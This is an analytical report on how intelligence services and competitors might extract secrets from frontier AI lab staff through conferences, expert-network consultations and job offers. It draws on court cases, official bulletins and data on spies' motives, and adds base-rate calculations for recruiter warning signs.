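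This can become elicitation, as in the following invented conversation. A visitor asks an engineer from a frontier lab why the paper uses a particular training setting, and the answer is on the poster. The visitor then asks whether the setting still works for much larger models. The engineer knows it does, but only from an internal experiment. The visitor then says, "I suppose that's why your last model was so cheap to train," and the engineer laughs and says the saving really came from the data. The engineer has given away two things the lab never published.

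A keen student could have said all of that in good faith. The visitor's purpose makes it elicitation, and the engineer can't see that purpose. But the engineer can notice that the questions moved from the paper to the lab's unreleased work, and then to how the lab builds its products. The conversation can also continue online. An author who has spoken to a hundred people at a poster will struggle to tell whether someone who sends a friendly message a week later was one of them.

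Dinners and parties around NeurIPS are even less formal. In 2025 the conference warned attendees to beware of unofficial events and said it had not authorised any event missing from its website. It did not mention spying. Most such events are probably what they claim to be, but guests must rely on the host to tell them who is paying.

### What labs would lose by publishing less

Labs can reduce some of this exposure by restricting what they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The reported aim was to stop competitors from benefiting, but an embargo also keeps a method from foreign governments. If a method that cuts computing needs threefold is worth about seven months of progress, a six-month embargo covers most of the time the method gives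 an advantage.

It does much less to hide the people. Zeki compiled its data more than a year after that report and still found thousands of researchers and engineers, because their career histories remain public even when their papers aren't published. Leaving names off future papers would hide them better, but the names on older papers are already public, and the results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that a determined reader could sometimes recover a missing name from other clues.

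Publishing less research would hurt science. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The public also loses information that customers and regulators would want. Sherwood News, summarising the Financial Times report, writes that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

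The effect on hiring is harder to judge. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. But current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep important training methods secret. Freedom to publish probably matters to some researchers, but it doesn't seem to have decided where most of the departing staff went.

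On balance, withholding a few valuable methods for some months seems better than hiding the people who work on them. Contribution notes may be an exception, because readers of a paper need someone to contact with questions but rarely need to know who kept the training run going. The engineer who did that work may disagree, since the note could be the only public evidence of it when they apply for their next job.

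## Paid consultations through expert networks

Expert networks also search public career histories for people who know a subject well, then pay them to talk. A paid consultation is a good pretext for intelligence services because strangers do offer professionals a few hundred dollars for an hour's conversation, and most of those strangers are probably who they say they are.

The industry owes much of its growth to American financial rules. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted rules requiring public companies to disclose important information to everyone at the same time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Primary Global Research at the heart of tech insider-trading crackdown* (2011), the rules increased demand for firms that could introduce investment analysts to outside experts. Capvision, a network that operates in China,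 had 395,000 experts by the third quarter of 2021, according to prospectus figures cited in Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* (2023).

### How a consultation works

Suppose an investment fund wants to know whether a company that rents out AI chips is any good. The fund asks an expert network for someone who has run large training jobs. The network's staff search their database and LinkedIn, then write to an engineer, describing the project without naming the fund. The engineer agrees to an hourly fee and answers screening questions, which help the fund choose between candidates. The fund and the engineer then talk for about an hour, and the network pays the engineer and may keep a transcript.

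The screening questions can collect information before anyone is paid. *Expert Networks*, a 2025 briefing by Pyzynski, an intelligence analyst at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reproduces six that a finance manager at the company received in 2023. Some only checked the manager's experience, but another asked what a revised price proposal must contain and invited a one-line answer.

AlphaSense's *AI-Led Expert Calls* describes a service in which an AI interviewer can ask the expert the client's questions, so the client doesn't have to join the call. Other people may read the answers later. AlphaSense advertises more than 260,000 transcripts from Tegus, a company it has absorbed. Asplund, in *Engineering leader at Tegus on building a data platform for expert interviews*, reports that access to this library, at $25,000 per user, contributed more to Tegus's revenue than its fees of $300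 to $400 per call.

Arrangements differ between networks, but the three parties typically know the following about each other:

| Stage | Network | Client | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Knows who is paying | Has no names yet | Not yet involved |
| First message | Knows the expert's name and career | May see a short profile | Knows the topic and the network's name |
| Screening | Sees the answers | Usually sees the answers | Doesn't know who the client is |
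| Call | May record it | Hears the expert, or reads the answers later | May learn the client's industry or region |
| Transcript | Stores it | Can reread it | Doesn't know who else reads it |

Even an honest network might not know who wants the answers. It knows which company pays the bill, but that company may be asking on behalf of someone else. A later message to the Lockheed Martin manager described the client as "a global market researching firm", and such a firm has clients of its own.

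### Confidential and material information

Confidential information is anything a person has a duty to keep secret, usually under an employment contract. Material non-public information, a narrower term from securities law, is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. Profit figures that a company will publish next week are normally both. A lab's unpublished method for filtering training text is confidential, but it might not affect any company's share price.

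According to SEC (2011), investors may legally buy expert advice through a network, but they may not trade on material non-public information that someone disclosed in breach of a duty of confidentiality.

Investors can avoid crossing that line by relying on what they call the mosaic theory, under which an analyst may combine public facts with unpublished details that are individually unimportant, even if the conclusion is important. The earlier calculation of a lab's training compute from three casual remarks worked the same way. But the theory only helps the investor, and an engineer who reveals how efficiently the lab's chips run may still have broken an employment contract, however trivial the number seemed.

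Like investors, an intelligence service can combine small pieces of information from many consultations, but it has no reason to care whether any piece is material under securities law. It can also spread its questions across several experts and networks, which limits what anyone can learn by reviewing each call separately.

### Primary Global Research and Capvision

Primary Global Research was a Californian expert network founded by a former Intel manager. In February 2011 the SEC charged two of the network's employees and four of its paid experts with insider trading, for passing technology companies' secrets to hedge funds and other clients. The SEC alleged that the experts' employers didn't know about the consulting work. According to the complaint:

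- Mark Anthony Longoria, a manager at the chipmaker AMD, received more than $130,000. Longoria passed on sales figures, and got the company's unpublished results from a colleague.
- Daniel DeVore of Dell received about $145,000 for information that included sales forecasts and the prices Dell paid its suppliers.
- Walter Shimoon of the manufacturer Flextronics received only about $13,600. Shimoon's information also covered Flextronics' customers, including Apple.
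- Winifred Jiau, who had contacts at the chipmaker Marvell, received more than $200,000. The network offered her to only a few clients, as a "private" expert.

The fees were $150 to $1,000 an hour, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Aggressively Targets Insider Trading and Expert Networks*. Even at the top rate, Longoria's payments would have covered 130 hours of consultation between January 2008 and March 2010, or more than an hour a week. A patient recruiter hopes to build much the same kind of long paid relationship.

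The SEC first put the illegal gains at nearly $6 million. Five days later, it added a hedge fund and four hedge fund managers and analysts to the case and raised the figure to more than $30 million. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against eight people linked to the network, including three of its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley firm at center of insider-trading crackdown*. DeVore and one of those employees, Bob Nguyen, had pleaded guilty by the time eWeek published *Former Dell, AMD Workers Face More Insider Trading Charges*.

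The buyers were investors, and nobody alleged espionage. But the case shows that some technology workers will sell their employer's secrets for an hourly fee, and that the employer may not notice for years. It also shows that an expert network's staff can help workers pass on secrets instead of stopping them.

Chinese state security police raided Capvision's offices in several cities in May 2023. According to the police account relayed by Radio Free Asia, Capvision paid people in defence and science to reveal sensitive information. When experts refused to answer a question, the company allegedly raised the fee or suggested that they answer indirectly, with examples and analogies. Its contracts also shifted responsibility for sensitive data onto the experts.

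This account warrants caution because it came from the police through Chinese media, and China defines state secrets very broadly. One commentator told Radio Free Asia that the Communist Party's real aim was to control information about the economy. The legal basis was also milder than the headlines suggested. Linklaters' *China strengthens enforcement under the Anti-Espionage Law* says the authorities acted because Capvision had failed to take precautions against espionage. Capvision promised to improve its self-regulation.

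Still, the alleged methods are plausible, because a salesperson under pressure to satisfy a client might use them. The raids show that Beijing understands what a foreign client could learn from an expert network, but they don't show that Chinese intelligence uses these networks abroad.

### What labs and networks allow

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have a public rule on paid calls with expert networks. Their staff may still be bound by such rules, which usually sit in employment contracts and internal handbooks. Google's public code of conduct, for instance, refers employees to a handbook on an internal website. Meta's code (2026) covers contractors as well as employees, and anyone who breaks it can lose their job. It would be very surprising if any frontier lab let current staff discuss unreleased models for money. It is much harder to tell from outside whether staff may take calls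 about the AI industry in general, and who must approve them.

GLG, one of the best-known expert networks, tells experts in its *Network Member Code of Conduct* to avoid sharing or misusing confidential information. AlphaSights warns in its *Expert Code of Conduct* (2025) that a breach can end the relationship. Two smaller networks have more detailed rules about employers. Synquery's *Code of Conduct* excludes anyone whose current employer forbids outside work, and Expertwired's *Quick Guide of Key Compliance Rules* bars experts from consulting for a direct competitor of their employer.

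These two rules leave gaps. An engineer at one lab couldn't advise a rival lab through Expertwired, but an investor with a large stake in the rival is not obviously a direct competitor. Both rules also concern the expert's employer, so as worded they don't stop someone who has left a lab from talking to its rivals. Other terms may prevent this, and a duty of confidentiality usually outlasts the job. But a former employee has no manager to ask permission, and may only vaguely remember which results the lab eventually published.

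### Three requests

Imagine an engineer who left a frontier lab three months ago and receives three requests through a network.

The first client wants an overview of the market for AI coding tools. The engineer can use public information to explain which companies compete and what customers care about. An interview about OpenAI in *Forum Key Insights*, published by Third Bridge, another expert network, is about as general. It offers opinions on whether Microsoft will benefit and Google will lose out. The engineer would breach confidentiality by supporting an opinion with the old lab's internal sales figures, or by naming a customer that neither company had announced.

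The second client asks when a rival lab will start its next big training run. The engineer has never worked there and is free to guess from public statements and news about data centres. The answer becomes a problem if the engineer learned it from a friend at the rival who had a duty to keep it confidential, or from a supplier that works for both labs. Shimoon was in a similar position to that supplier, because a manufacturer learns its customers' secrets. If the rival's shares trade publicly, the date could also be material information, and a client who traded on it could be breaking securities law.

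The third client asks which experiments the engineer's old team tried and abandoned. Unless the lab has published those failures, the client is asking for confidential information from the start. Wording the question vaguely doesn't make it much safer to answer. If a client asks whether companies in general should bother with a particular method and the engineer replies "I wouldn't," a competitor could learn everything it needs from that answer.

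This third case also has a grey area. Much of an engineer's skill is knowing what tends not to work, and engineers can't forget that when they leave a job. An employer can reasonably object to a former employee describing a specific unpublished result, but not to every opinion that the result has influenced.

The engineer can answer any of these requests properly without knowing who the client is. A market overview based on public facts is of little use to a spy, and the failed experiments would be confidential even if the client were an honest pension fund. The client's identity matters more after the first call, because an intelligence service may treat a harmless call as a test and come back with the third request.

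### Evidence that spies use this route

There is good evidence that spies pose as consultancies. In the case closest to AI, described in NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a South Korean consulting firm advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unspecified clients at upwards of $300 an hour. NCSC says the firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army, but doesn't name it or explain how investigators knew. The offer is almost indistinguishable from that of an ordinary expert network. The bulletin also lists AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts.

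Other cases mostly concern government. According to FDD (2026), the Singaporean Dickson Yeo built fake consultancies on LinkedIn a decade ago to recruit intelligence sources. In May 2026, a supposed Singaporean consultant reportedly offered a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for information about the committee's work. FDD also found more suspicious consultancy websites that summer, but says the evidence doesn't firmly tie them to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department alleges that recruiters in the case of the 13 seized domains pressed candidates for reports from "insider" sources. Companies are also targets, according to an FBI official cited in Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*.

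There is much less evidence that spies use genuine expert networks. The Lockheed Martin case is the most detailed public example, and it remains ambiguous. On 23 February 2023, someone from an overseas "expert network" emailed the finance manager, who asked for $100 an hour and whether the work would be regular. On a call, the manager learned that the client was in Asia. One question was how much it cost the company to source, build and deliver an F-16 fighter to the US government.

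Lockheed Martin's counterintelligence staff stepped in within 48 hours of the first contact. The manager described the F-16 question as strange but not suspicious and said they had intended to continue. By 7 April the manager had received four more approaches, about the skills needed for quality-control jobs, the pay and backgrounds of the company's cost analysts, electronic components, and ways to make fighter jets more cheaply. The FBI interviewed the manager, who later resigned.

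The people who made contact used LinkedIn profiles with stock photographs, and the company couldn't confirm whether they worked for the consultancy. Pyzynski's slide on the outcome has only the words "Intelligence interest?" The client could have been a spy, a rival manufacturer or an investor with a careless researcher, and the network may have been fake.

In a 2026 document, the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses the term "non-traditional collector" for someone who acquires proprietary information to support a foreign government's goals, even without being tasked, trained or paid to do so. ODNI adds that these people may act unwittingly. The category makes sense for a company protecting its secrets, since the loss is the same whether or not an intelligence service was involved. But official figures on foreign collection can therefore include many people who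 have never dealt with an intelligence officer.

In its latest report on American companies with security clearances, DCSA (2026) says that "exploitation of experts", which includes paid consultations, accounted for 21% of collection attempts. Only résumés sent to those companies were more common, at 28%. The figure shows that paid consultation is a familiar approach in the defence industry, but it doesn't separate real networks from fake ones and covers only attempts that someone noticed and reported. Software was among the most sought-after technologies, but DCSA gives no figure for AI.

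There is no public case of an intelligence service using a genuine expert network to reach the staff of an AI lab. Ordinary requests for lab staff's knowledge in 2025 and 2026 are also poorly documented, because networks don't publish them and the Third Bridge interview is undated. Investors have so much money in AI that such requests are surely common. A spy's request could easily go unnoticed among them, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no intelligence service has used a network this way.

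### The networks' defence

Expert networks argue that they prevent leaks better than their reputation suggests. AlphaSense says it requires disclosures before each call, has both people and software review the transcript, keeps full audit records, and waits for a standard period before adding a call to its library. GLG says most of its members understand the rules intuitively and violations are rare. Both companies are describing themselves to people they want as customers or experts, but they also have a strong reason to avoid scandal. When reporters tried to reach Primary Global in early 2011, nobody answered the phone and its office was locked.

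The better argument in defence of genuine expert networks is that they keep records. A spy who used one would leave a contract, payment records and perhaps a transcript, any of which could help investigators. A fake consultancy needs little more than a website and some stolen photographs, and its owner controls all the records. This may be why most of the public cases involve fake consultancies.

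The checks are less effective against the kind of leak AI labs fear most. A reviewer can recognise an unannounced profit figure, but will struggle to tell whether a remark about training data describes a published method or a secret one. Only the lab could say for certain, and a network can hardly send it the transcript without revealing what the client wanted to know. Keeping the transcript out of the library doesn't solve the problem, because the client already has the answer.

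## Job offers and frequent moves between firms

A job offer is an even better pretext than a paid consultation. Many engineers have never taken a call through an expert network, but nearly all have heard from a recruiter. They also have a good reason to hide the conversation from their employer, because a manager who learns they are interviewing elsewhere may pass them over for a promotion. So candidates tend to use a personal phone and email account, take calls outside working hours and tell few colleagues. A hostile recruiter would otherwise have to ask for these precautions.

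### Pay and turnover in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta was staffing a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wouldn't match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Muppidi's article *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that OpenAI signalled raises for some staff and told investors that its stock-based pay had risen more than fivefold in a year. A researcher could reasonably have mistaken a real message from Zuckerberg that summer for a fake.

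Very senior researchers still move between rival firms. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

The labs' retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, and their hiring ratios from the Zeki study, as reported by Fortune (2026). SignalFire and Zeki both analyse career data.

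| Company | Share of new hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67% implies that it loses about 18% of recent hires each year, and Anthropic's 80% implies a loss of about 11%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, according to Fortune (2025).

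These figures are approximate, and both companies behind them benefit from attention to the competition for staff, since SignalFire invests in startups and Zeki's business is data on talent. Their counts for Meta also differ. SignalFire found that two engineers joined for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), whereas Zeki found three. A fast-growing young company will also have many arrivals per departure even if its staff are no more loyal than those elsewhere.

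China has a similar market. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left its large internet companies within a year, and the best-paid specialists can earn 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) annually, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 of the departures were from ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, and about 30 of those people went to Tencent. Some of the article's information comes from recruiters, who earn more when people move.

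Hiring is slower in the rest of the technology industry. SignalFire (2026) puts overall tech hiring at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. An unexpected and very generous offer would look odd to most programmers in 2026, but much less so to someone who trains frontier models.

### What a normal hiring process draws out

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab interviews with a startup. On the first call, a recruiter asks what the engineer works on, how big the team is and why they might leave. Two of the startup's engineers then ask how to fix an unstable training run, and the most convincing answer describes one the engineer has fixed. Next, the engineer presents a past project to the team and takes questions. The startup may also want a work sample, such as a two-page plan for improving its training data. Finally, the engineer names some former colleagues as references and tells the recruiter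 how much pay and stock they would give up by moving.

The startup has a legitimate use for all of these answers. An intelligence collector who ran the same process would learn what the engineer has access to, what they dislike about their job, how much money they need, who their friends are, and any technical details they let slip. Although the fake consultancies in the Five Eyes bulletin paid for their trial reports, the unpaid work sample serves the same purpose.

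Questions about loyalty and money are normal too. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, apparently to find people who care about more than money. A recruiter working for an intelligence service could ask the same question and learn just as much from the answer.

Job candidates have more reason to say too much than paid experts do, because a cautious expert still collects the hourly fee, while a cautious candidate may lose the job to a more talkative one. Interviewers can avoid this by asking about published work or a hypothetical problem, and careful employers tell candidates not to reveal anything confidential. Even then, a candidate who repeatedly declines to answer may worry about seeming to have nothing to say.

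A sham hiring process is also easy to end. Real employers reject most applicants and often don't explain why. After three interviews, the collector can say the team has chosen someone else, and the candidate will probably be disappointed but not suspicious.

### Hiring skills, taking secrets and faking a job

Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, told Ars Technica that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". A company that hires lawfully wants the engineer to resign, start work and use their skill and general experience of training models, but not the old employer's files or unpublished methods.

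A rival firm breaks US federal law if it acquires, discloses or uses trade secrets through improper means. From outside, this can look identical to lawful hiring, because in both cases the rival wants the engineer to resign and take the same job there.

An intelligence service that uses a job offer as a pretext may want the engineer to stay at the lab, because an engineer who leaves stops learning the lab's secrets. It may therefore prefer to offer part-time advisory work that fits around the current job. Such an offer is arguably a better warning sign than high pay, although honest startups also look for part-time advisers.

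California law makes it easier for people to move between firms. The state doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar someone from joining a rival for a set period. Its courts have also rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which judges in many other places can treat a move as a threat to trade secrets because the employee will inevitably use what they know. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. Another decided in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) that merely possessing a trade secret isn't misappropriation.

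Labs can use non-competes where they are legal, and Fortune's 2025 article mentions strict ones among the ways companies keep researchers. A one-year clause would let many algorithmic secrets go stale before the researcher started a new job. It would do little against false recruiters, though, because a researcher waiting out a non-compete has free time and recent knowledge, and may see a consultancy that doesn't build AI as one of the few clients they can accept.

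### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of its technology, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarised xAI's complaint. xAI alleges that Li uploaded its confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. Keegan reports in *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets* that Li had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares back to the company. Li denies wrongdoing.

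The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him in August 2025, according to his court filings, as summarised in Tishler's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* (Beck Reed Riden). On 2 September, the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its data. Because the ban depended on the files rather than on what Li remembered, it didn't amount to a non-compete. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

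xAI sued OpenAI as well, over the departure of eight employees in quick succession. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code, and that OpenAI was behind it. Two of the employees had exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted app. xAI also claimed that a cloud storage link from the recruiter was a way to solicit stolen code, and OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to a description of employee benefits.

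Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She accepted that several employees had taken confidential information, but found no indication that OpenAI had "told or encouraged them to do so", the Daily Journal reported. xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June, this time without permission to amend it. She ruled that asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, and that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

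xAI, which Musk has since renamed SpaceXAI, filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Its suit against Li is separate, and the rulings in OpenAI's favour don't settle whether he took anything.

The case shows that legitimate recruiters can use methods that also raise suspicion of espionage. Official warnings treat a move to an encrypted app as a bad sign, and ICIJ's reporters had good reason to distrust a link from a stranger. OpenAI's recruiter used both while making real job offers. An AI engineer who took either as proof of espionage would have turned down an offer from one of the best-known employers in the field.

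It also shows how hard it is to trace a secret after someone changes jobs. Tishler compares it with *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of founding a rival with stolen code. The rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another accused employee had left WeRide, and the judge took that speed as evidence of copying. AI labs release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence. OpenAI may well have received nothing from xAI, but if it had, xAI would have struggled to show it. A lab abroad would be even harder to investigate than another American company. Both lawsuits also depend largely on copied files, and an engineer who explains a method from memory doesn't leave a download record.

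### State-backed talent programmes

Governments also compete openly for researchers. Talent programmes offer people working abroad a salary, research money or laboratory space if they bring their expertise to the country. China's best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Many other countries try to attract scientists in similar ways, and joining such a programme is usually legal.

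A new arrangement becomes a problem when a researcher hides it, keeps their existing job and hands over their employer's property. Beck Reed Riden cites the chemist Xiaorong You, who received a 14-year sentence in 2022 for crimes that included economic espionage. She had stolen formulas for coatings free of the chemical BPA while working for American companies. Prosecutors said that she and a Chinese partner had won government grants, including a Thousand Talents award for her, for a new company to make the coatings.

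Under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a foreign talent recruitment programme can count as "malign" if, for example, it requires participants to transfer intellectual property without permission or to recruit others. Researchers on federal grants must certify that they don't belong to such a programme. An engineer at a private lab usually has no federal grant, so the lab has to write its own rule.

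These programmes make it harder to distinguish a real job from a pretext, because a real job can still serve a government's aims. Espionage cases can also involve genuine offers. The US Department of Justice announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had received an offer from a Chinese startup. However, Chinese companies that pay specialists millions of dollars can attract people without a government's help. A researcher who leaves California for Tencent, takes no files and keeps the old lab's secrets has simply changed jobs, even if American officials would have preferred them to stay.

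### What a warning sign is worth

Most unsolicited job messages are honest, which limits how much a recipient can infer from any warning sign. The numbers below are invented because nobody has published a reliable rate of hostile messages to AI staff.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 recruiting messages is hostile, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of hostile messages but only 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are hostile and 80 of those show the sign. The other 99,900 are honest, and 4,995 of them show it too. The chance that a message with the sign is hostile is therefore

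80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

If 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, a sign that is 16 times as common in hostile messages as in honest ones raises the probability that a message is hostile from 0.1% to about 1.6%. More than 98% of the people who rejected a message because of that sign would be rejecting an honest recruiter. The probability that a message with the sign is hostile would be 14% if 1 message in 100 were hostile, and 0.16% if 1 in 10,000 were.

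Warning signs may also be more common in honest messages in AI than elsewhere. NCSC's list for civil servants includes high pay, flattery and fast replies. If 40% of honest messages to AI engineers had one of these features, only 0.2% of messages with that feature would be hostile, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from noticing it.

Several signs together are much more informative than one if they are independent, meaning that an honest message with one sign is no more likely than usual to have another. The following table assumes that each sign has the same 80% and 5% rates.

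| Signs required | Hostile messages caught, out of 100 | Honest messages flagged, out of 99,900 | Chance that a flagged message is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Two | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| Three | 51 | 12 | 80% |

Someone who waits for three warning signs before suspecting a recruiter will rarely suspect an honest one, but will miss about half of the hostile ones. The ones missed are likely to be the more skilful, since a competent intelligence service can read the official lists of warning signs and avoid them.

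In practice, the signs are often not independent. A startup that has just raised money and badly needs an engineer may, for that reason, offer high pay, flatter the candidate and reply within minutes. If 40% of honest messages with one sign also have the second, instead of 5%, then 2% of all honest messages have both, and the chance that a message with both is hostile falls from 20% to about 3%. Two signs with different causes would be a better pair, such as unusually high pay and a company address that belongs to someone else.

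Advice to look out for suspicious features therefore works best when it includes a quick next step. A 1.6% chance that a flagged message is hostile easily justifies a five-minute check, but not accusing the recruiter of spying, and perhaps not a full investigation. If a security team spent 20 minutes on each of the 5,075 flagged messages, it would need about 1,700 hours to find the 80 hostile ones, or about 21 hours for each.

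For a simple identity check, a candidate could find the recruiter's company independently, contact it through its published details and ask whether the recruiter works there. If 95% of honest recruiters and 10% of hostile ones pass, the 4,753 flagged messages that pass include only 8 hostile ones, or about 0.2%, while the 322 that fail include 72 hostile ones, or about 22%. An honest recruiter who fails because the receptionist is new can prove their identity another way, so the candidate can still get the job after a delay of a day or two.

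The check protects best against borrowed names and invented employees. It is weaker against a fake consultancy with its own website and telephone number, because whoever answers the phone will vouch for the recruiter. A genuine headhunter whose client had lied to them would also pass. Candidates can partly address that problem by asking for the client's name before any technical interview and checking the client separately. Real employers sometimes withhold their names in the first message, but they have little reason to do so when a candidate is about to discuss model training in an interview.

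## Money, ideology, coercion and ego as ways to recruit

A recruiter can use a good pretext to start a conversation with an AI engineer, but the engineer still needs a reason to hand over something valuable. Intelligence officers traditionally sort the possible reasons into money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, known together as MICE. According to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016), the scheme seems to have first appeared in print in a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

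### From MICE to RASCLS

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Randy Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that MICE is no longer useful. Burkett mainly objects that it encourages officers to look for weaknesses and treat spies as flawed people they must control. An officer who assumes that a committed source only wants money may make the source feel like hired help.

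One of Burkett's examples is the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames was close to bankruptcy and meant to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. Cherkashin said the KGB's one concern was Ames's safety, and that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might expose him. Ames then wrote down the names of virtually all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, a disclosure that his need for money doesn't explain.

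Burkett's alternative, RASCLS, comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. The letters stand for six tendencies that affect almost everyone:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour, such as help with a visa.
- Authority: people defer to apparent status, including the power to hire well-paid consultants.
- Scarcity: an offer seems more valuable if it may soon disappear.
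- Commitment and consistency: people who have agreed to something small tend to act in keeping with it later.
- Liking: people warm to those who praise them or share their interests.
- Social proof: people take their cue from what others do.

Commitment and consistency could explain why someone with nothing to be blackmailed about keeps writing small paid reports for a fake consultancy.

RASCLS describes how a relationship deepens better than it explains why anyone betrays an employer or a country. The experiments behind it mostly involved small requests, and Burkett's evidence about spies comes largely from reinterpreting famous cases. Charney and Irvin complain that the categories in MICE are so general that people make the behaviour fit them, and RASCLS has some of the same problem.

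### What the records of caught spies show

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a US Defense Department research centre, is the largest public study of spies' motives. It covers 209 American citizens, most of whom were convicted. The others include people who defected or died before trial, and people against whom there was clear evidence. Coders read press reports, books and other published material, then recorded each person's main motive and any lesser ones.

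The first three columns of figures show how many people had each motive as their only or main one, grouped by when they began. The last column shows how many in the most recent group had the motive at all.

| Motive | 1947–79 (68 people) | 1980–89 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any part, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
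| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, rose to almost 37%. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people who began since 1990, or 55%. The 28% figure in Herbig's summary is money's share of all motives recorded for that group.

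Since 1990, 60% of the spies in the study had volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60% of the rest, and family or friends recruited the others. Foreign services therefore recruited only about 16 of the 67 people, roughly a quarter. If a lab's staff resemble these spies, guarding only against unsolicited approaches would miss the volunteers, who were more common.

The 209 people in Herbig's study may not closely resemble AI researchers and engineers. Most of them passed on government secrets, and Herbig also counts people who leaked to the press or broke export controls. Herbig acknowledges that assigning motives is subjective. The coders didn't interview anyone, and sometimes had only the excuses a spy gave after arrest.

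The study also includes only known cases, which probably makes money look more important than it is. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary, so she had no sudden wealth to explain. The most recent group is incomplete because some spies stay hidden for decades. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who had given documents to Israel, 23 years after he stopped.

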